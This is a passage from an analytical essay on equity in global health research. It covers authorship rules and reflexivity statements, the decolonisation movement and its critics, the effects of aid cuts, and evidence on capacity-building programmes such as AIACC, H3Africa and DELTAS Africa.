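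Only three of the 15 questions are about authorship. Others cover how the study addresses local priorities, who helped to design it, who can use the data, what the funding did for the local team, and how the researchers protected local staff and participants. The editor then goes through seven points, including whether the first or last author is from an LMIC and, if not, why.

Letting authors explain themselves is sensible because a flat rule could do harm. Morton and colleagues note that some local researchers need to keep their names off a paper, for instance when its findings would anger an autocratic government. But editors have no fixed standard for judging the explanations. Morton and colleagues expected journals to work out what counts as a good explanation as the statements accumulated, and suggested publishing graded examples until then.

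### Evidence on the effect of the rules

The large counts are weak evidence about whether the rules work. Rees and colleagues found almost no change in authorship parasitism between 2014 and 2018, but nearly all of the rules came later. They also cite an earlier study that found a rate of 70% in 1999–2000. Differences between the studies probably explain part of the large fall from that rate.

Vecchio and colleagues cover a more useful period, 2018 to 2023, when the share of first authors from LMICs in the family medicine journals they studied rose from 59% to 85%, and the share of last authors from 55% to 74%. New attention to parachute research could explain some of this increase. But the researchers didn't compare journals with and without rules against it, and more than half of the papers were about upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil, whose research systems have grown.

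Because journals adopted their rules at different times, a better test would compare bylines before and after each journal's change with those in similar journals that had no rule. Researchers would also have to track the papers that the strict journals rejected. Suppose a journal rejects 30 papers for having no local author. Five teams add a local colleague who does real work, five add one in name only, and 20 publish unchanged elsewhere. The journal can report that it has eliminated authorship parasitism, although two-thirds of the papers it rejected were still published without a local author.

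IeDEA provides the best evidence of what an authorship rule can achieve, though the rule is the collaboration's own and not a journal's. Its southern African branch uses data from Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and has data centres in Cape Town and in Bern, Switzerland. Skrivankova and colleagues checked 157 papers based on the region's data. All of them had a local author, and 150 had one from every country that supplied data. Skrivankova's colleagues on the study include the branch's two leaders, but anyone can repeat the check by comparing each paper's author list with the countries that supplied its data.

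The same researchers then looked at who got which place on all 313 of the branch's papers from 2007 to 2020.

| Where the author worked | All author places | First author | Last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 35% | 32% | 36% |
| Low- and lower-middle-income countries | 16% | 9% | 3% |

Five of the six countries that supply the region's data belong in the bottom row, yet researchers from countries in that row were last authors on only nine of the 313 papers (3%). That figure somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the 313 include methods papers and commentaries that used no regional data. The imbalance also shrank over the period, as the shares of first and last authors from these countries rose. Still, almost everybody followed the rule, and it added local authors to the papers without giving many of them lead roles.

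South Africa accounts for most of the region's upper-middle-income research and has one of the two data centres, which is probably why the middle row looks so much better than the bottom one. The Global Burden of Disease study similarly has contributors in most of the world but does its modelling in Seattle. A data centre in Malawi or Zambia would probably change the last column more than any rule about authorship.

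### Who sets the question

Smith objected to the 2018 debate on the grounds that better authorship criteria would miss the earlier stages, when people decide what to study, whom to fund and how to interpret the data. A local first author may, for example, have worked on a question that someone in London chose. The wider political critique of global health starts from the same objection.

Reflexivity statements can reveal some of this. *Exploring the use of solid fuels for cooking and household air pollution* reports a study in poor urban settlements in Malawi and Kenya. The team write in their statement that British, Kenyan and Malawian researchers designed the study together and applied jointly for funding. The two research assistants were employed full-time and trained throughout the project, and one helped write the paper.

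*Ethical Guidance for Medical Schools and Medical Students in High-Income Countries*, by contrast, began as an exercise for master's students in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. The team invited colleagues from Ghana and elsewhere after the results turned out to be of wider interest. Both papers have African co-authors, so counting African names in the bylines would not distinguish them, but the statements show that Africans helped to choose the question for the other paper and not for this one. The Utrecht team were frank about inviting people late, and this did less harm than it would have done in a trial because they were reviewing published guidance rather than collecting samples.

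An editor has no easy way to check a team's answers, and writing them can become routine. One team published two reviews whose titles both begin *Costs and cost-effectiveness of community health worker programs*, one on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria and the other on the health of mothers and children. The two reviews' statements open with the same paragraph, apart from a reference number. That is reasonable when the same people did both, and the team usefully acknowledges there that no government officials from LMICs were among the authors, although such officials are a key audience. But a reader can learn more from copied text about a team in general than about who chose the question in a particular study.

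Local influence on the research question may make the research better as well as fairer. Merson and colleagues say that the people who collect data steer later analyses towards problems that matter where they work. They also found that researchers were more willing to share data once they trusted how others would use it. They were describing their own platform and had no comparison group, but the second point is plausible, because a hospital that has seen outsiders publish its records without acknowledgement has little reason to share more.

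### Token authors, paperwork and fees

The obvious way to get round a journal's rule on local authorship is token authorship, which means listing a local researcher who had no real part in the work. Rees and colleagues suspect that this helps to explain why papers with more than ten authors seldom lacked a local one. A token author gains a publication but becomes answerable for an analysis she had no chance to check. Token authorship also makes byline counts less reliable as evidence of local participation, because they include token authors along with researchers who ran the study.

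A strict rule makes token authorship more tempting, since adding a name is much easier for a foreign team than sharing control. Reflexivity statements partly address this, because a team that added a name at the last minute must either admit it, which few would do, or invent a role for that person in front of co-authors who know it is false. Asking each local author to confirm the statement separately would make inventing a role riskier.

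Statements also take honest teams time to write. The requirement would apply to any partnership between a high-income country and an LMIC, including one that an LMIC researcher leads. A professor in Kampala with one British co-author would have to answer 15 questions that a British team studying patients in Leeds would not. Funders and universities may add their own forms, as Morton and colleagues would like. This work takes little time compared with running a trial, but it is hardest for people without a research office to help them. A journal could reduce the burden by accepting a short version when the first and last authors both work in the country studied.

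Publication fees are the most expensive barrier, and a journal could adopt every rule in the table without changing its fees. Many journals charge authors thousands of dollars to make a paper free to read. Rees and colleagues think such fees may deter African researchers from submitting to journals based elsewhere. Morton and colleagues suggest that publishers consider making research from LMICs free to read on their websites, but one of their seven points for editors is whether the team has money for open access. That point favours a well-funded foreign team over a local one that paid for its own fieldwork.

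In early 2023 *Nature* removed its open access fees for authors from more than 70 LMICs. This helps the few researchers who publish in *Nature*, but most publish in other journals, which set their own fee policies. *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem*, by August, Shrestha and colleagues (September 2026), still lists the removal of financial barriers among the changes that global health publishing needs. In the meantime, it advises teams to choose journals that take equity seriously and to help junior colleagues learn to write papers.

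## The movement to decolonize global health and its critics

People who want to decolonize global health think fairer bylines would still leave the important decisions with funders and institutions in rich countries. They trace this arrangement to empire. *Colonization and decolonization of global health* (Hussain, Sadigh and colleagues, 2023) argues that colonial powers advanced medicine when a disease affected their own people, and did so for local people only when it suited the colony. The field's name later became tropical medicine, then international health, then global health. *Will global health survive its decolonisation?* (Abimbola and Pai, 2020) says the field has yet to shed its colonial structures.

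Concerns about colonialism in global health predate the slogan of decolonizing it. Devex's *The activists trying to decolonize global health* notes that critics raised questions of neocolonialism about the Rockefeller Foundation more than a century ago. The slogan spread through universities, and students at Harvard's school of public health held a conference on it in February 2019. Devex still described a loosely connected discussion rather than a movement that year. Krugman (2023), in *Global health and the elite capture of decolonization*, doubts that there was a single starting point. The earliest definition he found in a global health journal is from an April 2019 article on Indigenous health promotion.

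Use of the term grew rapidly during the pandemic. Büyüm, Kenney and colleagues (2020), writing as early-career practitioners in *Decolonising global health*, saw the crisis as a chance to rethink the field. They pointed out that COVID-19 hit marginalised people hardest within rich countries too, including migrant workers in Singapore. A public health student writing for IntraHealth International linked the calls for decolonization to that year's Black Lives Matter protests.

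### Leaders, questions and money

The movement makes separate claims about who leads, whose knowledge counts and who controls the money, and someone could accept one without the others.

The claim about leadership is the easiest to check. Abimbola and Pai say that global health organisations are led by more Harvard alumni than women from low- and middle-income countries. In a talk summarised in York University's *Recap* (2025), Luchuo Engelbert Bain said that two thirds of global health agencies have their headquarters in high-income countries. Organisations can change these figures by appointing different leaders or moving their headquarters.

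The claim about knowledge concerns whose questions and standards guide research. Seye Abimbola, a Nigerian health researcher at the University of Sydney, uses the term "foreign gaze" for writing with outsiders in mind. Suppose a local anthropologist in Sierra Leone studies burials during an Ebola outbreak. For readers in Geneva, she would explain why families wash the dead and how this spreads the virus. Local health workers already know that, so for them she would write about which elders could persuade a village to change. The second paper would help the village much more, even though both have a local author.

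Abimbola accepts that the foreign gaze is sometimes necessary, for instance when the lessons are meant for outsiders who will work on the next outbreak. He worries that local experts who write mainly for foreigners simplify what they know and may come to believe the simpler version. The same could happen in a climate assessment if an author in Lagos leaves out what she thinks reviewers in London won't follow.

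The structural claim is about who controls budgets and institutions. For Abimbola and Pai, decolonizing means removing "all forms of supremacy" from global health, including those of class and caste within poor countries and of headquarters over country offices. Büyüm and colleagues want a shift in leadership, in knowledge and in the field's basic assumptions. *Developing an agenda for the decolonization of global health* (McCoy, Kapilashrami and colleagues, 2023) goes further and includes the corporations and financial systems that extract wealth from poorer countries. Mishal Khan and her co-authors made a narrower proposal in 2021, a roadmap for reforming organisations led from high-income countries.

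Abimbola and Pai write that "what is on the table is as important as who is around the table". A foundation could, for example, appoint a Kenyan director and still decide in Seattle which diseases its grants will target.

### No agreed definition, and mostly Northern authors

Critics complain that nobody can say when global health would count as decolonized. Two literature reviews support them. *Decolonizing global health* (Amri, Filart et al., 2025) examined 99 papers and found no agreed definition. *Contemporary accounts and future directions for decolonising global health* (Stewart, Amsalu et al., 2026) examined 129, of which 95 were commentary or opinion, and found no consensus on where to start. Some definitions hardly overlap. *Countering Coloniality in Global Health* defines decolonization, at its most basic, as undoing colonialism so that Indigenous people get back their land and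 life, a standard that moving a charity's headquarters from London to Nairobi would do very little to meet.

Ijeoma Nnodim Opara, a doctor at Wayne State University in Detroit, replies in *It's Time to Decolonize the Decolonization Movement* (2021) that it is fine for the word to have many meanings, since people can then attack different parts of the problem at once. She wants colonised peoples to decide what success looks like and how to measure it. Her answer is reasonable for a movement but less useful to a funder who has to choose between two reforms this year, especially if a health ministry and an Indigenous group in the same country want different things.

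Opara objects that people in Europe and North America have taken over the debate. She describes a rush to set up centres, win grants and design courses on decolonization, while grassroots leaders are left behind and writers such as Frantz Fanon and Amílcar Cabral go unmentioned. Consistent with her complaint, only 22% of the first authors in Amri and colleagues' review had an affiliation in a low- or middle-income country, whereas 42% of the seventh IPCC assessment's authors work in the Global South. The two categories differ, since Singapore and Saudi Arabia are in the Global South but have high incomes, but the gap is still embarrassing for a movement concerned with who gets to speak.

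Both reviews covered only texts in English, and Amri and colleagues included only papers that used "decolonize global health" or a close variant. Latin American scholars developed much of the theory, but the reviews missed work in Spanish and Portuguese, so the true Southern share is probably higher.

Supporters largely concede Opara's point. Madhukar Pai, who works in Montreal, later co-wrote *Shifting power in global health will require leadership by the Global South* with Bandara and Kyobutungi. The paper calls the movement "prone to elite capture". Where the movement's authors work affects which arguments get attention, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. For example, a professor in Boston may find it easier to rewrite a syllabus than to give up a grant.

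### The quarrel over checklists

Chaudhuri, Mkumba and two colleagues criticised the roadmap of Khan and her co-authors within months, in *Decolonising global health* (2021). Two of the four had also written the 2020 paper with Büyüm. They credited Khan's group with being, as far as they knew, the first to set out how to turn theory into practice. But they objected to its call for "metrics", "checklists" and a "map", which they said colonisers had long used as instruments of violence.

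Colonial officials' use of maps doesn't show that maps are harmful when others use them. The stronger reason to distrust checklists is that an organisation can complete one without giving up any power. For example, it can report that three of its twelve board members are African while the other nine still decide the budget.

Khan and her co-authors had a good reason to want measures, though. Many institutions issued statements against racism in 2020, and Khan's group feared that these would make leaders look committed and let them escape accountability. Without a measure, nobody can show that a promise has been broken. Measuring control would partly address both concerns. For example, a charity could publish how much money each country office can spend without asking headquarters.

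### Evidence of benefit and failing governments

Other critics think the movement underrates what global health has achieved. Hellowell and Schwerdtle (2022), in *Powerful ideas?*, note that the movement's literature draws on critical race theory and question where its ideas would take the field. One worry is that writers who treat scientific standards as Western will neglect evidence that a programme works. The campaign that eradicated smallpox relied on money and expertise from outside most of the countries where people were dying of it.

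Supporters can answer that the standards used to judge a programme are themselves a choice. *Decolonising global health evaluation* argues that evaluators often measure the Global South against Northern expectations. This is a fair objection to a score for "good governance" or to a decision to count HIV infections but not untreated back pain. It is a poor objection to a vaccine trial, because whether a vaccine prevents measles doesn't depend on who asks. Deciding whether measles should come before clean water is a value judgement, and the answer varies with who makes it. The 1995 dispute over the value of a life also mixed up factual questions with value judgements.

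Hellowell and Schwerdtle's criticism also raises the possibility that blaming colonialism excuses governments that neglect their own people. Opara's essay could be criticised for this, because it describes some political leaders in formerly colonised countries as puppets of outside powers. That may be true of particular leaders, but saying so doesn't help voters when a minister steals money meant for their clinic.

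Others in the movement have accepted this point. In letters to *The Lancet* in 2021, Pascale Allotey and Daniel Reidpath, who worked in Malaysia and Bangladesh, said that poorer countries must confront the "cronyism, tribalism, poor governance, and patriarchy" in their own societies. Abimbola and Pai agreed completely. They replied that researchers in poorer countries had to "lean in" by calling out parachute research, founding journals and building good schools of public health, which they admitted would take money and political action. *Decolonising global health in the Global South by the Global South* (Sharma and Sam-Agudu, 2025), written from India and West Africa, still found little discussion of the South's own part in maintaining colonial patterns.

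### Táíwò's objection to the word

In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University, accepts the original meaning of "decolonization", in which a colony becomes a self-governing country. He rejects the wider meaning now in use, in which people must also purge their languages, institutions and ideas of anything that came with colonial rule. Africans have adopted, argued over and changed ideas such as democracy and individual rights. He argues that calling those ideas colonial treats Africans as passive and ignores the choices they made.

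Táíwò was not writing about global health, but his argument is a serious problem for anyone who regards epidemiology as foreign to Africa, since African epidemiologists have made it their own. It has little bearing on the movement's complaint about money, because Ugandans do not need a theory of knowledge to object when a board in Geneva decides which Ugandan clinics get drugs.

Stewart and colleagues use a separate word, "coloniality", for patterns of power that began under colonialism and outlasted it. Amri and colleagues note that Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, wrote in 1965 about outside control that continued after independence, mainly by economic means. The wider usage of "decolonize" therefore has an African history and is not just a fashion from American campuses. But "Ugandans should control this budget" is a clearer demand than "decolonize this budget", and it is easier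 to check whether it has been met.

### What institutions changed

Some institutions had begun to change before the student campaigns. Oxfam International, for example, was already moving its headquarters from Oxford to Nairobi. The campaigns therefore did not cause every reform that fits their demands.

Boards have changed slowly. In 2022 the Gates Foundation appointed Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire, to its new board. The same year, the research group Global Health 50/50 reported that nationals of high-income countries held about three quarters of the board seats at the organisations it studied, while nationals of low-income countries held 2.5%. Masiyiwa's appointment also shows that nationality is a limited measure, since a billionaire may have more in common with the foundation's other board members than with a nurse in Harare.

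The evidence on staff is mostly anecdotal. A practitioner writing for FHI 360, an American non-profit, recalls a project with 17 leadership posts, only one of which was held by a national of the host country. Local experts have since taken over many such posts and, in the writer's view, have done the work equally well. That judgment is plausible, but it is an insider's impression and does not rest on a comparison of results.

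The clearest figures are on direct funding. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the largest national aid agency, promised to give a quarter of its funding directly to local organisations by 2025. By its own count, the share was 10.2% in the 2022 financial year and 9.6% in 2023. American contractors had the staff to handle the agency's accounting rules, but a small Malawian charity usually didn't, so the rules favoured existing recipients even when the agency's leaders wanted change.

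These figures describe seats and payments. They don't show whether new leaders funded different work or whether anyone's health improved as a result.

### Self-reliance after the aid cuts

The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that July. Britain and other donors also announced cuts. In August, Ghana's president, John Mahama, hosted a summit on African "health sovereignty" in Accra, and in September he launched the Accra Reset at the United Nations. Its supporters want African countries to finance more of their own health care, make more of their own medicines and have more say in global health institutions.

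Donor withdrawal matches only part of what the movement had asked for. Abimbola and Pai had imagined a future with "no dependence, only mutual learning", and an African government that pays for its own clinics no longer needs a donor's permission to run them. But they also wanted rich countries to act as allies and enablers, and Opara called for reparations and for funding that would let colonised communities carry out their own plans. A hypothetical health programme illustrates the difference between these proposals and a donor's withdrawal.

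| | Total budget | Money the ministry controls | Ministry's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor pays $8 million and decides how to spend it | $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| Donor pays $8 million and lets the ministry decide | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| Donor leaves | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |

The ministry gains full control whether the donor hands over the decision or leaves, but if the donor leaves, the ministry has no additional money to control. The cuts also put African researchers out of work, who are among the people needed to make self-reliance work.

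Those who see an opportunity in the cuts reply that governments had little reason to fund health care while donors were paying for it. African leaders promised in Abuja in 2001 to spend 15% of their budgets on health, and most of their governments have never done so. Losing aid suddenly may push some finance ministries to spend more, after two decades of targets failed to. But it can't do much for the poorest countries, where even 15% of the budget buys very little care, and patients who lose their HIV drugs need treatment sooner than tax reform could fund it.

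The United States has since offered health funding on new terms. Under an agreement signed in December 2025, it promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya pledged to raise its own health spending by $850 million. More of the money was to go through the Kenyan government and less through American charities, as critics had long wanted. But a Kenyan court soon suspended the parts of the deal that involved sharing health data with the United States. Direct funding gives a government more control over delivery, but it does not necessarily let that government set the conditions of the aid.

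### Who sets the agenda of an assessment

The Global Burden of Disease study has far more contributors than the IPCC, but the IPCC does better when assessments are judged by who sets the agenda, because governments in the global South help decide what its reports cover.

It does less well at giving poor people a say, because a government may ignore its own poorest regions. Abimbola and Pai's concern about supremacy within countries applies here. For example, an environment ministry in Delhi or Brasília can secure a chapter that the people most exposed to floods never asked for.

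Researchers could study this by tracing each question in an assessment's outline to the person or government that proposed it, and by recording which proposals were dropped and who opposed them. The dropped proposals matter most, because a list of authors can't show that somebody from a poorer country asked for a chapter and didn't get it.

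## What capacity-building programmes achieved

A fairer agenda does little for a country that has nobody to carry out the research. Governments and charities have therefore paid for capacity building, which includes training, posts, laboratories and other support meant to leave a country able to do its own research. The British government and Wellcome alone spent £873 million on dedicated programmes in poorer countries between 2016 and 2021, according to *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* (Kasprowicz, Jeffery and colleagues, 2023). These programmes trained thousands of people, but it is much harder to find out what those people went on to do that they wouldn't have done anyway.

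### Why the results are hard to measure

Funders have mostly measured what is easy to count. In *Measuring the outcome and impact of research capacity strengthening initiatives*, Pulford, Price and colleagues (2020) collected 668 measures that programmes had used or researchers had proposed. Of these, 265 were outputs, which a programme controls directly, such as the number of people who take a writing course. Another 400 were outcomes, which are changes in what those people do, such as publishing more papers. Only three were impacts, which are longer-term changes, such as fewer deaths from a disease.

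Most of the outcome measures were too vague to use. Only six of the 400, including "number of competitive grants won per year", were clearly defined, sensitive to change and tied to a set period. One of the vaguer measures was an institution's "enhanced reputation & increased appeal", which two evaluators could easily score differently.

Even a good measure needs a comparison group, because programmes choose promising people, who tend to do well with or without help. *Building capacity* (Vinson, Clyne and colleagues, 2019) compared the 197 trainees of a week-long American course in health research with 125 people who had applied in the same years and scored about as well but not got a place. If, for example, 30% of trainees and 22% of the unsuccessful applicants later won a grant, the course would probably deserve credit for eight percentage points rather than 30.

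Few programmes in poorer countries have done this. Cole, Aslanyan and colleagues (2014), in *Dilemmas of evaluation*, blame funders, many of whom gave rigorous evaluation low priority. The comparison need not cost much. The organisers of the IPCC's chapter scientist scheme, for example, could compare the careers of the best applicants they rejected with those of the people they chose.

Without comparison groups, one can at least ask how far a programme's results went:

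1. People completed the training.
2. They won research grants of their own.
3. An institution kept working after the programme's money ended.
4. Others used the work in an assessment or an emergency.

Each step matters more than the last but is harder to credit to a single programme, because by then the researchers have usually had several funders.

### Climate research timed for the IPCC

The clearest attempt to reach the last step was a project called Assessments of Impacts and Adaptations to Climate Change (AIACC). While preparing its third assessment, published in 2001, the IPCC found very little research on how climate change would affect developing countries. It helped design AIACC to fill some of the gaps in time for the fourth assessment in 2007. START, an international organisation that trains researchers in global change, ran the project day to day.

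Hay, Larson and Perez (2007) visited 17 of AIACC's 24 regional studies for their *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP GEF Project*. The UN Environment Programme, which had overseen AIACC, hired them as outside consultants. They counted more than 350 participants in 50 developing countries, while START's *Assessments of Impacts and Adaptation to Climate Change (AIACC)* gives 46 countries. The teams trained over 100 early-career researchers and professionals and produced 108 peer-reviewed papers. The IPCC's fourth assessment cites AIACC findings more than 100 times, and 27 team members served as its lead or coordinating lead authors.

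This was cheap. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4* (2009) puts the total cost at $12.09 million, including work and facilities that participants contributed. The IPCC's entire third assessment cost about $15 million in cash and about the same amount in kind.

The references to AIACC studies are better evidence of the project's effect than the 27 IPCC authors are, because most of those studies would probably not have been done without its funding. The IPCC chose the authors while the project was still running and may well have chosen some of them for earlier work, so they don't prove the "remarkable success" in building capacity that the evaluators claim. The figures for individual teams add to this doubt. One African team published 12 peer-reviewed papers and supplied no IPCC authors, while an Asian team published none and supplied three.

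Still, 27 authors is a large number for one project. Five wrote for the volumes on physical science and mitigation. If the other 22 all worked on the impacts volume, they made up an eighth of its 176 lead authors, going by the total in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* (2007).

AIACC could have had more influence with better timing. Most teams wrote their papers near the end of the project, and about as many papers missed the IPCC's deadline as were cited in the assessment. The organisers rescued some findings by putting peer-reviewed reports online. A programme meant to contribute to an assessment needs to start at least a year or two earlier than its research plan suggests, because datasets arrive late and journals are slow.

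Some of the training also failed. A workshop in England was supposed to teach every team to turn global climate model results into local projections, but the participants lacked the technical background to follow it. Most team leaders were unhappy with their mentors, who were too busy with their own jobs. Mentoring worked better when a team picked its own adviser. A team studying malaria and cholera around Lake Victoria found that the models' temperatures didn't match local records, so it had to study recent climate variations instead of future changes.

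The evaluators had no formal record of what the teams could do before AIACC, so they had to infer it. They judged that the gains were "vulnerable" and that institutions would lose skilled people and contacts without new money. Some new money came in 2006, when Canada's IDRC and the British aid department launched an African adaptation programme in which AIACC members took leading roles.

The same two funders later supported the Collaborative Adaptation Research Initiative in Africa and Asia (CARIAA), which ran from 2014 to 2018. Lafontaine, Volonté and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative adaptation research initiative in Africa and Asia*, counted over 600 outputs, but only 62 were peer-reviewed papers, and the rest included blog posts. They also credit CARIAA with contributing to more than 20 local or national plans and to policies in 11 countries. Such contributions matter more to people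 who live with floods than IPCC citations do, although "contributing" can mean anything from supplying the main idea to attending a meeting.

CARIAA's successor, CLARE, already lists 14 people from its research projects as contributors to AR7 and its special report on cities. Four of them work at British institutions, and a fifth divides her time between Durham and Cape Town, so the number of Southern scientists whom CLARE has helped into the IPCC is about a third lower than 14. CLARE has also trained early-career researchers to review IPCC drafts, which costs little and doesn't require a government's nomination.

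### The Degrees Initiative and solar geoengineering

The Degrees Initiative, a UK-based charity, pays scientists in poorer countries to study solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles high in the atmosphere. North American and European researchers developed most of the science, yet any side effects, such as a weaker monsoon, could fall mainly on countries that had little part in it.

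The Degrees Initiative's *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025) lists 14 researchers funded by the initiative who have posts in AR7: one coordinating lead author, eight lead authors and five review editors. It reports that the initiative has funded 27 IPCC authors or editors in total, including those who served in earlier assessments.

This shows that Degrees funds people whom the IPCC respects, but not that its grants led to their IPCC roles. Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science is serving for the third time. Others came from fields such as hydrology and anthropology and, in the charity's words, "have added" solar geoengineering to their work. To measure its effect, Degrees would have to compare researchers who joined the IPCC only after their first grant with similar scientists who had no grant.

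Critics fear that research grants can make solar geoengineering, a drastic step, look like an ordinary policy option. Scientists who build careers on the subject have a reason to want the research to continue. Supporters in rich countries can also point to colleagues in Ghana or Thailand as a sign that the global South accepts the idea, and governments may feel less pressure to cut emissions. In 2022 a group of academics began campaigning for an international agreement not to use the technology. They also want governments to oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies, including the IPCC. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023.

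Andy Parker, who founded Degrees, replies that the grants let researchers ask their own questions and ensure "an informed Southern voice wherever SRM [solar radiation modification, or solar geoengineering] is discussed". Rich countries will probably go on studying solar geoengineering whether or not anyone funds work in Accra, so refusing to fund that work would leave the field to the people who already dominate it. A government that wants to oppose deployment also needs experts who can say how it would affect local rainfall. Without them, it must rely on foreign models to make its case.

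That is a good answer on expertise, but it only partly answers the complaint about who sets the agenda. A grantee can choose her question within solar geoengineering, but she can't spend the grant on flood warnings if her country needs those more. In AR7, two of the charity's researchers are lead authors and two are review editors of the same chapter. It covers how the Earth would respond as temperatures stabilise, so it is a natural place to assess solar geoengineering. Nothing suggests that Degrees tells them what to write. But if one charity funds both a chapter's authors and the editors who check how they handled criticism, critics will doubt the result. The IPCC could easily avoid this by choosing at least one review editor with no such funding.

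### Health programmes and their own accounts of success

Health programmes have had far more money than AIACC, but most of the evidence comes from the people who ran or joined them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Wellcome began H3Africa, a human genetics programme, in 2012. By H3Africa's own count, the two funders invested $176 million in 51 projects across 30 countries, with 467 trainees and 703 publications. Its investigators had also won 21 further NIH awards, according to *Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa)*, a summary by the NIH official who directed the programme (Troyer, 2023). The programme also left behind degree courses in bioinformatics, and stores for blood and tissue samples in Uganda, Nigeria and South Africa. The central NIH fund stopped supporting it after ten years, and staff were still considering how to continue some support when Sprouse (2022)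 reported.

H3Africa has an unusually good baseline for measuring change. *Building local capacity for genomics research in Africa* found no significant rise between 2004 and 2013 in the share of African genomics papers with an African first author. Repeating that count for the following decade would show whether Africans now lead more of the research, which the total of 703 papers does not show.

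The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI) aimed mainly to train more and better doctors, but also to strengthen local research. Between 2010 and 2015 the United States gave $130 million to 13 African medical schools and a coordinating centre. Omaswa, Kiguli-Malwadde and colleagues (2018), in *The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI)*, report over 376 papers, ten new medical schools and a network that grew to 60 schools. Many of these researchers worked at the schools or the coordinating centre, and they relied on the schools' annual surveys and on visits by people involved in the programme. Some of the new schools might have opened anyway, because many African governments were expanding their universities.

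DELTAS Africa, which Wellcome and the British government fund, pays groups of African institutions to train scientists. It had supported over 1,167 fellows by 2025, according to STINT (2026). Kasprowicz and colleagues, most of whom worked for the groups they studied, compared how four of the first 11 groups judged their own progress. The funder required 13 numerical measures, such as the number of meetings held. The four groups planned 222 measures between them. About two thirds of these measured outputs and only one measured an impact. The groups never used 35 of them, partly because they didn't know how to collect the data. Their managers thought the numbers didn't capture wider effects, such as trainees going on to teach others.

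The oldest of these efforts began in 1988, when the Fogarty International Center, the part of NIH that works with other countries, started training HIV researchers from developing countries. Fogarty says the original programme, which it merged with another in 2013, trained more than 2,000 people from 100 countries. It also describes a university in Lima that built on a single training grant to win about 20 NIH grants and contracts. Few results show independence so clearly, although Fogarty naturally chose one of its best examples.

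*Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* reports a more typical result. It followed 21 staff at an Indian medical college, who contributed to 18 papers in the five years before the programme began and to 49 after it, between April 2014 and April 2019. Thirteen of them started their own research projects, but the number of papers they led as first author rose only from eight to 11. Even the larger rise is hard to attribute to the training, because Indian medical research was growing anyway and the study had no comparison group of similar untrained staff.

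### Ebola in Lagos and Omicron in southern Africa

On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Laboratories at Lagos University Teaching Hospital and Redeemer's University identified the virus within days. The Redeemer's group, led by the molecular biologist Christian Happi, had spent years studying Lassa fever with American partners. Lassa causes similar symptoms, so the group already had suitable equipment and staff who knew how to test for a dangerous virus.

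Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and WHO declared the outbreak over on 20 October. Fast testing helped, as did health workers who traced nearly 900 contacts, many of them using an emergency system that Nigeria had built to fight polio. Genome sequencing did more to improve knowledge of the outbreak than to stop it. Researchers sequenced the full virus genomes from 12 of the 20 patients and found that all the infections went back to the one traveller. The genomes also supported the conclusion that nobody had carried the virus from Nigeria to another country.

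Happi's centre later sequenced the first African genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, according to Troyer. H3Africa can fairly claim some credit because Happi was one of its investigators, and so can the World Bank, which also funded his centre. If each funder reports the laboratory as its own success, anyone who adds up their reports will overestimate what the money achieved.

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found the coronavirus variant that became known as Omicron. A laboratory in Botswana, part of a partnership with Harvard that had studied HIV since 1996, sequenced samples from four foreign travellers and found an unusual number of mutations. In South Africa, a private testing company noticed that a common test failed to detect one of the virus's genes, and a national sequencing network led by Tulio de Oliveira, another H3Africa investigator, worked out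 why. South Africa told WHO on 24 November, and two days later WHO classed Omicron as a variant of concern.

Scientists elsewhere would have found Omicron soon, since a laboratory in Hong Kong sequenced the virus from an infected traveller at about the same time. But southern African scientists could also show that the variant was spreading fast, and in early December a laboratory in Durban published one of the first tests of how well vaccinated people's antibodies worked against it. This work gave other countries an early warning and some idea of what to expect.

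Many countries responded to South Africa's announcement of the Omicron variant by banning travellers from the region. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries within a day, and the United States barred most foreigners arriving from eight countries until the end of December. Dutch officials then found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. De Oliveira warned that cancelled flights were also delaying the chemicals his network needed for sequencing.

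A travel ban can delay an epidemic, but not by much. If infections double every three days, keeping out 90% of infected travellers delays it by about ten days, and by less if the virus is already spreading locally. The countries that reported Omicron lost a holiday season's tourism to such bans. A health minister who remembers this may hesitate before announcing the next variant. Donors who pay for sequencing could reduce that risk by also promising to compensate countries for losses after an early report.

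### How far each programme got

The table gives the furthest step for which each programme has reasonable evidence.

| Programme | Furthest step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIACC | Use in an assessment | Over 100 references in the IPCC's fourth assessment | Many papers missed the deadline |
| CARIAA | Use in policy | Over 20 local or national plans | Size of its contribution |
| CLARE | Authors in an assessment | 14 named contributors to IPCC reports | Several work in Britain |
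| Degrees Initiative | Authors in an assessment | 14 researchers with posts in AR7 | Some were IPCC authors already |
| H3Africa | Use in an emergency | Work on COVID-19 by Happi and de Oliveira | Both had other funders |
| MEPI | Lasting institutions | 47 of 51 new posts expected to continue | Participants' own forecast |
| DELTAS Africa | Training | Over 1,167 fellows | Few measures of later results |
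| Fogarty HIV training | Independent grants | About 20 NIH grants and contracts in Lima | A hand-picked example |

DELTAS Africa's low ranking is probably due as much to the measures it chose as to its results. It has trained more people than H3Africa and may have done at least as much for African science.

### Duration, control, posts and location

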